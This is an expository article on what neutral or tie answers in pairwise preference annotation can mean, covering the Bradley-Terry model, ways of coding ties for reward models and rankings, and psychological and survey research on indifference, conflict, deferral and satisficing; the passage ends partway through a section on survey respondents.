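# Neutral answers in pairwise preference annotation: what they can mean and how to model them

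## Pairwise comparison and the neutral answer

In pairwise preference annotation, an annotator sees two outputs, usually answers to the same prompt, and says which is better. The psychometrician L. L. Thurstone gave the method a statistical basis in 1927, and researchers have since used it to study tastes, attitudes and consumer products. It now supplies much of the data developers use to train and rank AI models.

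Pairwise comparison is appealing partly because annotators need no scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where anyone can write a prompt and compare the replies of two anonymous language models. The site uses comparisons instead of scores because a large, mixed crowd cannot easily share one grading rubric. But comparison is not always easier. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators agreed 77% of the time when they passed or failed single generated videos, but only 55% of the time when they compared two. The gap remains after correcting for chance agreement (0.49 against 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper attributes the lower agreement to pairs of similar quality, where annotators have to break the tie somehow.

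The annotators can be paid crowdworkers or subject experts; MultiPref, a public dataset of compared chatbot answers, contains labels from both. On Chatbot Arena they are visitors to the site, about 90,000 of them by January 2024. Increasingly, they are language models acting as judges. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, asks two commercial models to pick a winner or declare a tie. It runs each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Some projects use both people and models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, gave the same 150 pairs to three people and four model judges.

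These judgments have a few uses. Chatbot Arena turns votes into a public ranking of models. Developers fit reward models, which learn from comparisons to score new outputs, and then train a language model (the "policy") to produce outputs that score well. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), for example, annotators compare how two responses handle private information, and their annotations become the reward signal for training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the compared pairs.

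Pairwise comparison is simple when every annotator names a winner. In a forced choice, the annotator must name one option as better, even if they have no preference. Other interfaces add a button labelled "tie", "about the same", "no preference" or "cannot say". A neutral answer is any recorded response in which the annotator names neither option as better, whatever the wording on the screen. Chatbot Arena has two such buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", and neutral answers are common there. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses about 1.26 million votes, of which "both are bad" alone makes up roughly 17%.

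Designers disagree about whether to offer a neutral answer. ISO 5495, the international standard for paired comparison tests, prescribes a forced choice. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) departs from this by letting listeners choose "No preference" between two recordings, so that recordings that sound alike can be distinguished from recordings that divide opinion. The paper acknowledges that researchers still debate the effects of the extra option. Lian and colleagues argue that a tie button does not remove the ambiguity, because there is no standard for how close two outputs must be before an annotator should press it.

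### The Bradley-Terry model

Most rankings and reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It starts from a positive weight w for each option and lets A win in proportion to its share of the total weight:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Now write each weight as the exponential of a score, w = exp(s). The score s is the option's latent strength: "latent" because nobody observes it, and one can only infer it from who wins. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_A), and write d for the strength difference s_A − s_B. The result is

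P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The probability that A wins depends only on d, the difference between the two strengths. Adding ten points to both strengths changes nothing, so comparisons alone cannot show whether two answers are both excellent or both terrible. A wins half the time when d is 0, 73% of the time when d is 1, and 88% of the time when d is 2. Conversely, if A wins a share p of the comparisons, then d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

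By the same formula, the probability that B beats A is 1 / (1 + exp(d)). The two probabilities add up to 1 for every value of d, which leaves no probability for a neutral answer. Even two options of equal strength never tie under the model, and each wins half the time.

Another way to write the model makes the reason plainer. Suppose the annotator perceives d plus some random error, names A when the sum is above zero and names B when it is below. If the error follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula again. A neutral answer would need the sum to land on zero exactly, and for a continuous error that has probability zero. So when *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) sets the predictions of several models beside observed wins and ties, it has no tie predictions to display for Bradley-Terry. (Statisticians have had extensions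 that give ties their own probability since the 1960s.)

To fit the strengths, an analyst codes each judgment as y = 1 if the annotator prefers A and y = 0 if the annotator prefers B, and looks for the strengths that minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all judgments:

loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ], with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Chiang and colleagues fit their ranking this way. Reward models are trained with the same loss, with a neural network computing the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. In both cases, no value of y is defined for a neutral answer, so whoever fits the model has to decide how to handle it.

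### Three ways to make it fit

In 100 judgments of a single pair, 42 might favour A, 30 might be neutral and 28 might favour B. Analysts usually drop the 30 neutral judgments, split each into half a vote for each side, or assign each to A or B by a coin flip.

| Treatment | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 42 | 28 | 60% | 0.405 |
| Half votes | 57 | 43 | 57% | 0.282 |
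| Fair coin | 57 on average | 43 on average | 57% on average | about 0.28 |

The same 100 people thus put A ahead by 0.405 if neutral answers are dropped, or by 0.282 if each counts as half a vote for A and half for B. The gap widens when more answers are neutral. If 7 people had chosen A, 90 had answered neutral and 3 had chosen B, A would get 70% with neutral answers dropped and 52% with them split.

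Dropping neutral answers is common in training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses before running DPO. The 60% figure correctly describes the 70 people who chose. Treating it as the preference of all 100 assumes that the 30 neutral answers would split in the same proportion, 18 to A and 12 to B. That might be right if the neutral annotators were a random sample who happened not to look closely, but it is a strange assumption about people who looked closely and found neither response better.

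Dropping neutral answers is defensible when the only question is which option is ahead. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) discards ties, arguing that they carry no information about direction, and presents the result as a best case. Lee's rule of thumb is that a study needs 2.63/δ² decisive judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, where δ is the distance of A's share of those judgments from one half. If A's share is 60%, δ is 0.10 and the study needs 263 decisive judgments, or about 376 in all if 30% of the answers are neutral.

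Lee also reports that other ways of coding ties shrink the margin and raise the required number. Half votes do shrink the margin, to δ = 0.07, and the rule then gives 537. But the rule assumes that every judgment is a whole vote for one side, and half votes vary less than whole ones. Using the smaller variance brings the requirement back to 376. The two treatments are therefore equally good for detecting that A is ahead, but they give different values for how far ahead it is, which is what a reward model learns.

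The other standard choice is to count a neutral answer as half a vote for each item. The analyst sets y = 0.5 in the loss above, which gives −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is smallest when p is one half, that is, when d is 0. Every neutral answer therefore pulls the two strengths together, and the pull is stronger the further apart they are. This method assumes that a neutral answer is evidence that the two items are equal.

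The convention is old and still standard in 2026. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, list the labels 0, 1 and 0.5 (for "equally preferred") in their review of the basics, without defending the choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives half a vote to each side for every tie in MultiPref. Evaluators do the same with win rates. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which compares language models that play judges questioning a lawyer, reports a "weighted" win rate that counts each tie as half a win and a "strict" one that counts only outright wins. The two rates put the models in nearly the same order, which is some reassurance when only the order matters.

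Others apply the 0.5 label selectively. Lian and colleagues use it for two videos that have both passed inspection, where it stops the reward model from giving a few of the good videos excessively high scores. They do not use it for two videos that have both failed, since one may be far more deformed than the other. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) makes a similar distinction with simulated annotators. If two stretches of behaviour are almost equally good by the annotator's standard, the pair gets the label 0.5, but if even the better one falls below a set level, the simulation discards the query. The simulation can apply these rules because its designers wrote the annotator's standard, whereas with real people somebody has to find out which case applies.

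An analyst can assign neutral answers to A or B by coin toss after annotation, or a forced-choice interface can lead annotators with no preference to pick a side at random. On average, both methods give the same result as counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each side. But a single round of random assignment adds noise. With 30 neutral answers, A's share will typically fall between 54% and 60%, which puts d between about 0.17 and 0.39.

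A forced choice also depends on undecided annotators being equally likely to pick either answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, model the underlying response as one of three values (for A, for B, or neither), and a forced choice replaces "neither" with the toss of a fair coin. They chose a fair coin because it is the most favourable case for forced choice, and they point out that an unfair or unknown one adds further confusion. Suppose that undecided annotators favour the answer on the left, at 60 to 40, and that A always appears there. Then A collects 18 of the 30 and its share rises to 60%, with three percentage points of that due to its position on the page. Randomising the order would remove this bias, but it would not recover the 30 neutral answers, which are indistinguishable from other votes in forced-choice data.

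### The label and what lies behind it

Each treatment assumes something about what annotators meant by the neutral answer, which the label does not record. An invented example shows how much the label can leave out. A tenant asks whether she may pay for a boiler repair and deduct the cost from her rent. Answer A is long and covers many circumstances, while Answer B is short and easy to follow. Three annotators compare them, and all press "tie".

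Marta thinks the two answers would serve the tenant equally well. Idris thinks A is much better on coverage and B is much better on clarity, and he cannot decide which should count for more. Joan knows no tenancy law. She suspects one of the answers is wrong but has no idea which.

The data file now contains three identical rows. For Marta, the label 0.5 is about right, and dropping her row would discard a real finding that the two answers are equally good. For Idris, 0.5 misses most of what he thinks, because he sees two large differences that favor opposite answers. An instruction to put clarity first would have let him choose immediately. Joan's row reflects the limits of her own knowledge. A housing lawyer might have picked a winner in seconds, so a reward model that learns from Joan's row that the two answers are equally good may be learning something false about the law.

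Saravanan and colleagues distinguish the recorded label from the process that produced it. Their third value covers ties, refusals, abstentions and cases where the options cannot be compared, and they do not assume that it means any one of these in particular.

Some ties are recorded without any annotator judging the two items equal. When a judge model in *LaoBench* returns output that the software cannot parse, the software retries once and records a tie if that also fails. This rule is meant to avoid favouring either side, which is sensible for the win rate, but it gives formatting errors the same label as considered verdicts of equality. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, the tie count includes pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so two people with firm, opposite opinions affect the win rate in the same way as two people who see no difference.

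Votes from Chatbot Arena suggest that the processes also behave differently over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose that a voter presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below what that voter finds acceptable. That depends on the absolute quality of the two answers, which d does not measure. In the fourteen pairs of unchanged models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across all the pairs of unchanged models in the study, the share of "tie" votes did not rise in the same way, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. An analyst who counted every neutral answer as half a vote for each side would have seen such a pair drift toward equality, even though voters who named a winner still preferred the same model as often as before.

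## Neutral answers that come from comparing the options

Marta and Idris both compared the answers about the tenant's boiler before pressing "tie". Marta chose it because the answers seemed equal, and Idris because he was torn between them. Another annotator might have compared them just as carefully and missed a real difference. Most of what researchers know about these situations comes from studies of shoppers, gamblers and coffee drinkers, and some of the best-known findings have not held up well.

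### Indifference, indistinguishability and conflict

Indifference means that the annotator judges the two options equally good, or sees nothing at stake in the choice. Suppose two summaries of a council meeting report the same four decisions in a different order. An annotator who only wants to know what the council decided has no reason to favour either. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the more extreme case of choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag from a runaway trolley. A small improvement to either option should be enough to end the indifference. If one summary also gave the date of the next meeting, an annotator who cared about that at all should prefer it.

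Indistinguishability means that a difference in value may exist but is too small for this annotator to notice. Two summaries of an article might differ by a few words, and one might read very slightly more smoothly. An editor going line by line would pick the smoother one, but the annotator sees no difference. If the interface highlighted the words that differ, some of the neutral answers should turn into votes for the smoother summary. Highlighting would do little to change the answer of an indifferent annotator, who has already seen the differences and does not care about them, and it would not help a torn annotator decide which difference matters more.

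Conflict means that strong reasons favour each option and the annotator cannot settle the trade-off. Suppose a man asks whether to lend his brother money for the third time. Advice A is to refuse, because neither of the earlier loans was repaid. Advice B is to offer a smaller loan on written terms, which would keep the peace in the family. The annotator can see exactly how the two differ and still be unable to say whether protecting the man's money or keeping the peace matters more. As with Idris, an instruction about priorities, such as putting the man's savings first, should settle the answer. Flanigan and Si model conflict and indifference as distinct hidden states, and illustrate conflict with the choice between saving a thousand people and saving one's own mother.

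The same instruction could also move an indifferent annotator, one who had weighed the savings against the family and found that they balanced exactly. Telling this indifference from an unsettled trade-off takes a different test, but it helps to first consider differences that are too small to notice.

### Just noticeable differences and chains of ties

A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect. In the simplest version, the annotator picks A when the strength difference d is above some threshold t, picks B when d is below −t, and gives a neutral answer in between.

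The psychologist Duncan Luce showed in 1956 that this has an odd consequence. In his example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The drinker is given 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with one hundredth of a cube more, so that the last contains five. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so the drinker will call every pair of neighbouring cups equal, but still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

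Ties that come from indistinguishability are not transitive, unlike real equality, where A must equal C if A equals B and B equals C. Suppose two summaries tie when their latent strengths differ by less than a threshold of 1. If three summaries have strengths of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the second ties with both the first and the third, but the third beats the first.

A developer who compares each new version of a model only with the previous one might collect nothing but neutral answers in ten consecutive comparisons, even though the latest version is plainly better than the original. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each side would give all the versions the same score.

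Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, list this limit on discernment among the reasons people depart from rational preference as economists define it. One condition of that definition is that if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. Luce's coffee drinker violates this condition by finding no cup better than the next but the first better than the last.

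Conflict can break the same condition. The annotator who is torn over the brother's loan may find that A is not better than B, and that B is not better than a slightly weaker draft of A, but still prefer A to that draft. If a chain of ties ends in a clear preference, at least one of the ties was not equality. We cannot tell from the chain alone whether the differences were too small to see or the reasons too hard to weigh.

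### The small-improvement test

Suppose the annotator gives a neutral answer to A and B, the two pieces of advice about the loan. We then improve A slightly by replacing a clumsy sentence with a clear one, and call the result A+. Finally, we ask the annotator whether they prefer A+ to A and whether they prefer A+ to B.

If A and B are equally good and A+ is better than A, then A+ must also be better than B, however small the improvement. An annotator who prefers A+ to A but cannot choose between A+ and B therefore seems not to have regarded A and B as equal. Conflict easily explains this, because a clearer sentence does not settle whether the man's savings matter more than his family. Philosophers have used the argument to support the stronger claim that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

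The obvious reply is that annotators may not notice a tiny improvement. The new sentence stands out when they compare A+ with A, because everything else is identical, but it is only one of dozens of differences between A+ and B.

An annotator with no conflict can notice that A+ is better than A and still give a neutral answer when comparing either one with B, so checking that they notice the improvement is not enough to establish conflict. Let the threshold be 1 again, and let A have strength 0, B 0.8 and A+ 1.2. The annotator prefers A+ to A because the gap of 1.2 is above the threshold. A and B tie because their gap is only 0.8, and A+ and B tie because their gap is only 0.4.

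A further improved version, A++, avoids this problem if it is noticeably better than A+, for example with a strength of 2.4. The original tie means that B is at most one threshold above A, and A++ is more than two thresholds above A, so A++ must beat B. If comparing A++ with B still produces a neutral answer, a single fixed threshold cannot explain it. But the threshold may vary between pairs. People probably detect small differences more easily between near-identical texts than between texts that share almost no sentences, so the threshold for A++ against B could be much larger than the one for A++ against A+.

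As a control, the designer can make similar edits to other pairs whose options look just as different but involve no serious trade-off. If the edits usually produce a preference in those pairs but not in this one, conflict becomes the likelier explanation. The designer can also keep improving A until the annotator prefers it. With a threshold of t, the answer stays neutral while d goes from −t to t, and this range should be narrow if the annotator discriminates well. With a serious conflict, the answer should stay neutral over a much wider range.

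The test is therefore best at ruling out explanations. If the annotator immediately prefers A+ to B, a serious conflict is unlikely, but A and B might have been equal or separated by a difference too small to see. If the annotator still gives a neutral answer, they were not indifferent between A and B, or they could not notice the improvement. A single answer from one annotator also proves little, because people sometimes answer the same question differently on another day.

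### Parity, vagueness and incomplete preferences

An annotator may still give the neutral answer after one piece of advice has been improved enough for anybody to notice. The annotator may just need more time, but it is also possible that there is nothing more to find out and neither piece of advice is better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. One of her examples is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative. Neither seems to be, and they do not seem equal, since a slightly more creative Mozart would still not surpass Michelangelo. She denies, however, that they are beyond comparison. Imagine a hopeless sculptor who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and improve him in small steps until he matches Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no single small step could turn a sculptor who is comparable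 with Mozart into one who is not, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. (Incomparability as defined above includes parity. Chang keeps the word for pairs that stand in no relation of value at all.)

Her argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, although removing all of them does. The resemblance lends support to a rival explanation, defended by the philosopher John Broome, that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. As A improves, it goes from clearly worse than B to clearly better, passing through a zone where it is indeterminate which is better. Small improvements usually leave A inside that zone, so a neutral answer still fits, and no fourth relation is needed to explain it.

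Annotation data are unlikely to settle this dispute, because under either account neutral answers should persist when one option is slightly improved. Whether two options are on a par or it is indeterminate which is better, giving them equal scores is a mistake, since equal scores imply that the slightest improvement to either one would make it the better option.

Economists usually ask only what a person prefers, not what is really better. The basic relation is "at least as good as". Hamadi and Kaci (2019), in *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, define two options as indifferent when each is at least as good as the other, and as incomparable when neither is. The standard theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. This assumption rules out incomparability, so indifference is the only possible reason for having no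 preference.

In 1962, the economist and mathematician Robert Aumann dropped the assumption that a person can compare any two options, which he considered the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He showed that options can still be given numerical scores without it. If a person prefers A to B, A has the higher score, but A may also have the higher score when the person finds the two incomparable. Every reward model gives a number to every output, so its scores rank pairs that the annotators might not have ranked.

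A preference can be incomplete because a person's tastes are incomplete or because their beliefs are, and Karni and Vierø (2020) measure the two separately in *Comparative Incompleteness*. The annotator torn over the loan has incomplete tastes, since no further fact about the brother would determine how much family should count. Someone who cannot say how likely the brother is to repay has incomplete beliefs, which is closer to a lack of knowledge.

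### Experiments on putting off a choice

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic on how people choose between options they have declared equal. One gift package contained $20 in cash and a coupon book worth $18. The other contained a coupon book worth $32 and an amount of cash that each subject set to make the two packages equally attractive. When the subjects had to pick one a week later, 88% picked the package that was better on whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. If they had chosen at random, about half would have done so.

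One proposed explanation is that people want a reason for their choice, and "it has more of what matters most" is a good one. The packages may also never have been quite equal, because people weigh cash and coupons differently when naming a price than when making a choice. Either way, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a forced choice between equally good options is like a fair coin toss. An annotator who has to choose between a thorough answer and a clear one might habitually choose the thorough one, even after judging the two equal overall.

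When people do not have to choose, they may put the decision off. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested this in *Choice under Conflict*, published in 1992. In one study students imagined a one-day sale of compact disc players. They could buy a player or wait until they had learned more, and different groups saw different offers. Shafir and colleagues give the results:

| Players on offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
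|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 66% | not offered | 34% |
| Sony at $99, top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

If people always chose the option they valued most, adding a second good player could draw buyers from the Sony but could not make more people wait. Indifference between the players does not explain the increase in waiting either, because a shopper who thought them equally good, and both better than waiting, could have bought one of them.

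The shoppers might have reasoned that two bargains in one shop meant more bargains elsewhere. Tversky and Shafir addressed this possibility in other studies. In one, subjects first looked through the full list of twelve gambles or student apartments. They then saw two of the options and could choose one or ask for another from the list, at some cost. On average, 64% asked for another when the two options involved a trade-off, compared with 40% when one option was clearly better. In a different study, 80 students could exchange $1.50 for a prize worth a little over $2. When the prize was a metal pen, 75% took it. When they could have either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones, only 47% took a prize.

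Tversky and Shafir took this as evidence for conflict, but a pair that is hard to trade off is usually also a pair of similar overall value. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tried to separate the two in seven studies with students. Adding a second, equally attractive product raised the share who bought nothing by 11 percentage points on average. Whether the products differed on two features or four made no significant difference, although more trade-offs should presumably mean more conflict. Adding an inferior product instead raised purchases by 14 points. Dhar concluded that people put off choosing when the options are close in overall attractiveness, because they are unsure which they prefer and could easily change their minds.

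When 30 students thought aloud while deciding between two equally attractive products, those who bought nothing voiced about as many thoughts in favour of one (2.6 on average) as of the other (2.4). Those who bought a product voiced 2.6 thoughts in favour of their choice and 1.4 in favour of the alternative. Those who bought nothing also voiced more thoughts in total, which gives no sign that they were avoiding the work. Dhar distinguishes this kind of indecision from indifference, where a person does not care which outcome occurs.

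Two of Dhar's later studies come close to the predictions for annotators. Asking students to rate every feature before choosing increased the share who chose neither option by 17 points, so a closer look made the decision harder. Asking how much they would pay for each feature reduced that share by 15 points, but had no significant effect when one product was clearly better. The pricing results would be expected if the students had been stuck on a trade-off and the exercise gave them a rate of exchange between features. They also fit Dhar's own explanation, that pricing the features helped students see a small overall difference more clearly.

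A neutral answer may mean only that time ran out. Medical Xpress (2016) reports a model by Sudeep Bhatia in which a person puts off a decision simply because no choice has emerged by a certain time. Closely matched options and hard trade-offs could both cause this by slowing the decision down. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) reports seven experiments in which people also put off decisions because they considered them important, independently of conflict. An annotator with several hundred comparisons to get through may not consider any of them important.

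The more serious problem is that the effects may not replicate. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reports 40 large replications with 26,703 participants in total. These included studies that compared a trade-off with a single option, a trade-off with a clearly better option, and hard trade-offs with easy ones. The results cast doubt on all of these effects. Simonson also co-wrote the 1993 review that presented the earlier findings as evidence for choice by reasons.

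The replications show that researchers cannot count on a hard trade-off to make more people put off the choice, though people may still sometimes feel torn. Designers should therefore not take a high neutral share as a sign of conflict, or a low one as a sign that there is none. The percentages above also cannot be used to predict how often annotators will answer "tie", especially since annotators do not get a better pair of answers by waiting.

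### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists have looked for incomplete preferences by letting people pay to postpone a choice. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had subjects choose between lotteries and let them postpone committing for a small cost. An indifferent subject should not pay, because either lottery will do and committing now saves money. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that the small gain from committing immediately was meant to rule out indifference. The design is in effect a small-improvement test in which the improvement is money.

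Danan and Ziegelmeyer found preferences to be "significantly incomplete", but that conclusion depends on why people paid to postpone choosing. Someone with a definite preference today might pay a little to keep both options open because they expect to feel differently tomorrow or to understand the lotteries better. Postponing would then reflect a taste for flexibility. In annotation, a "come back to this later" button would have the same ambiguity, but a neutral answer that the annotator cannot revise would not.

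*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with real goods in which some subjects had to choose and others could defer at a small cost. When subjects who could defer did choose, their choices were generally more consistent with each other than those of subjects who had to choose. A model in which people have incomplete preferences, and choose an option only when it beats the others, explained their choices and deferrals together better than the standard model of rational choice.

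A designer who offers a neutral answer would hope for this gain in consistency, but part of it may come from selection. If people defer on the pairs they find hardest, the remaining choices will be easier and so more consistent, whether the hard pairs involved a conflict or a difference too small to see. The experiment gives better evidence that forced choices on hard pairs are inconsistent than it does for any particular explanation of why those pairs are hard.

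Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, studied prospects whose odds were unknown. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that were inconsistent with the combination of completeness and certainty independence, the assumption that mixing both options with the same sure outcome does not change which one a person prefers. Dropping either assumption could explain these choices, so they designed a second experiment to distinguish the two explanations. About half of the subjects behaved as predicted by a model of incomplete preferences in which a person ranks one prospect above another only if it is better under every set of odds the person considers possible.

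*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* concludes that unequal weighting of probabilities, mistakes and intransitive indifference (the pattern in Luce's coffee cups) cannot explain its results. Of these experiments, it therefore provides the strongest evidence against the explanation that people failed to notice small differences. But the incompleteness it found came from uncertainty about the odds, which is a matter of belief, so the finding applies more to annotators who are unsure of the facts than to those who know the facts and cannot weigh prudence against family.

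Someone who prefers to leave a choice to chance can also appear to have incomplete preferences. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) attribute the deliberate randomising in their experiment to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Someone who hedges chooses a mixture to avoid relying entirely on one uncertain option. This is probably rare in annotation, because annotators seldom gain or lose anything from the outcome. An annotator who asks the software to pick at random could still be indifferent or unable to rank the options, and we could not tell which from the request alone.

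## Neutral answers that come from something other than comparison

Joan, the annotator who knew no tenancy law, read both answers about the boiler and pressed "tie" because she could not judge them. Other annotators give neutral answers because nobody has told them what "better" means, because both options fall below their standard, or because a neutral answer takes less effort than comparing two long texts. In each of these cases, one option may be much better than the other. Much of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, where researchers have long disagreed about what people mean when they choose the middle of a scale.

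### Lack of knowledge

Suppose Answer A tells the tenant she may deduct the repair from her rent and Answer B tells her she may not. Joan can see the contradiction, but she needs to know the law to tell which answer is right, so highlighting the contradiction would not help her.

Lack of knowledge differs from indistinguishability, although in both cases the annotator misses a difference in value. A difference too small to notice becomes noticeable as it grows, but a factual error may not become easier to notice as it gets worse. To someone who knows no law, a dangerously wrong answer in confident prose can look as good as a slightly wrong one. Whether Joan gives a neutral answer therefore depends mainly on her and the subject, and much less on the strength difference d.

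Sometimes no annotator could tell which answer is more accurate. If two answers give different attendance figures for a village fair in 1911 and no record survives, even a historian would have to guess. More often the facts exist but take twenty minutes to find, and the annotator has only two minutes. The neutral answer then comes partly from missing knowledge and limited effort.

Annotators who cannot judge a comparison do not always give a neutral answer. Joan, for example, might have picked the longer answer because it looked more thorough. The number of neutral answers therefore does not reliably show how many annotators could not judge.

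### Unclear criteria

"Which is better?" can mean several things, and an annotator who does not know which the designer intends may decline to choose. Suppose one recipe takes twenty minutes and another takes longer but tastes better. The annotator could easily rank them for a weeknight or for a dinner party, but the instructions don't specify the occasion.

Uncertainty about what the designer wants resembles conflict, and an instruction to put speed first would settle both. The designer can tell them apart by asking which recipe the annotator personally prefers. An annotator who was only unsure what the designer wanted will answer immediately, while one torn between speed and taste will still be unable to choose.

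The prompt, like the instructions, can be unclear. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. The user could have wanted either, and an annotator can't tell which by reading the responses more closely.

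Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to compare the "quality" of chatbot responses, and deliberately left the term undefined. Two annotators judged each of 720 pairs, and 20% of their judgments expressed no preference. The two gave the same answer on 59% of the pairs, only one had a preference on 22%, and they chose opposite responses on the remaining 19%.

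No group in the experiment received a precise definition, so the results don't show how many neutral answers one would have prevented. The opposite choices suggest that annotators often interpret an unclear criterion in their own way. Such a criterion may therefore produce confident disagreement as well as neutral answers.

### Judging each option against a standard

An annotator who presses "both are bad" has judged each option separately. Let c be the lowest latent strength that this annotator finds acceptable. Both options are bad if s_A and s_B are both below c, and both are good if s_A and s_B are both at least c.

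Suppose c is 0, A has strength −3 and B has strength −1. Then d is −2, and under the Bradley-Terry model B would win a forced choice 88% of the time. The annotator may see clearly that B is better and still press "both are bad". If we add 4 to each strength, the strengths become 1 and 3 and both options are good, but d is still −2. These answers depend on how good the options are and how strict the annotator is, and d measures neither.

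The standard can also change while the options stay the same. If annotators become stricter, c rises, and they can label two responses "both bad" that they once accepted, even though d has not changed.

Absolute judgments can create ties even when the interface has no tie button. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot responses, annotators score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues derive preferences by subtracting one score from the other. Two useless responses that each score 1 therefore tie, even if one is also rude, and the result is the same as for two excellent responses that each score 5.

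Separate ratings can imply different preferences from direct comparison. Dsouza and Kovatchev had annotators compare responses in pairs and, at a different time, rate each response individually from 1 to 5. An annotator's ratings implied the same answer as that annotator's direct comparison on only 60% of the pairs. On 28%, one method produced a preference and the other did not, and on 12% the preference reversed. Nobody did the same task twice, so some of this disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, equal ratings don't necessarily mean the annotator would have answered "tie".

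### Saving effort and avoiding responsibility

The psychologist Jon Krosnick gave the standard account of effort saving in surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* (1991). He proposed that when a good answer would take substantial effort, some people satisfice, meaning they give an answer that is merely satisfactory. In the milder form, they search their memory incompletely or weigh what they find in a biased way. In the extreme form, they skip both steps. An annotator who satisfices might read only the opening lines of each response, or press "tie" without reading either.

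On this account, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. Neutral answers should therefore be more common when the responses are long, when annotators are tired or bored, and when they find the material hard to read.

Closely matched options also take more work to compare. An annotator who is saving effort will therefore press "tie" more often when d is near zero, and so will an annotator who cannot see small differences. A high share of neutral answers among close pairs is consistent with either explanation.

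Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested Krosnick's account with nine experiments in three household surveys. Many survey researchers had believed that a "no opinion" option keeps people who have no opinion from inventing one. The account predicts that some people who do have an opinion will also choose this option, to avoid the work of reporting it.

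People were most likely to choose the option when they had the least education, when they put little effort into the interview, and when the question came late in the survey. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time, which would have been expected if people had invented many of the extra answers. Because of these results, many survey organisations stopped offering the option.

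The finding about education is weak evidence for effort saving, because people with less schooling may also know less about the issues. The findings about effort and late questions are more convincing, because people don't lose political knowledge during an interview.

People may also give a neutral answer to avoid responsibility. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reports that Adam Berinsky found that some people say "don't know" to hide unpopular opinions on controversial subjects such as racial integration. An annotator comparing two responses about physically disciplining a pet might prefer the one that gives advice, but not want a record of having approved it. Someone whose employer checks their answers against an approved key might also choose a tie because they expect a wrong tie to count against them less than a wrong preference. In these cases the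 annotator has already compared the responses, so asking for more effort would not change the answer, but making the answers anonymous might.

### What survey respondents meant by "neither"

Neither account shows what a particular neutral answer meant. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked the respondents. In spring 2008, interviewers visited about 3,100 people in mainland Britain and asked each of them one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers.

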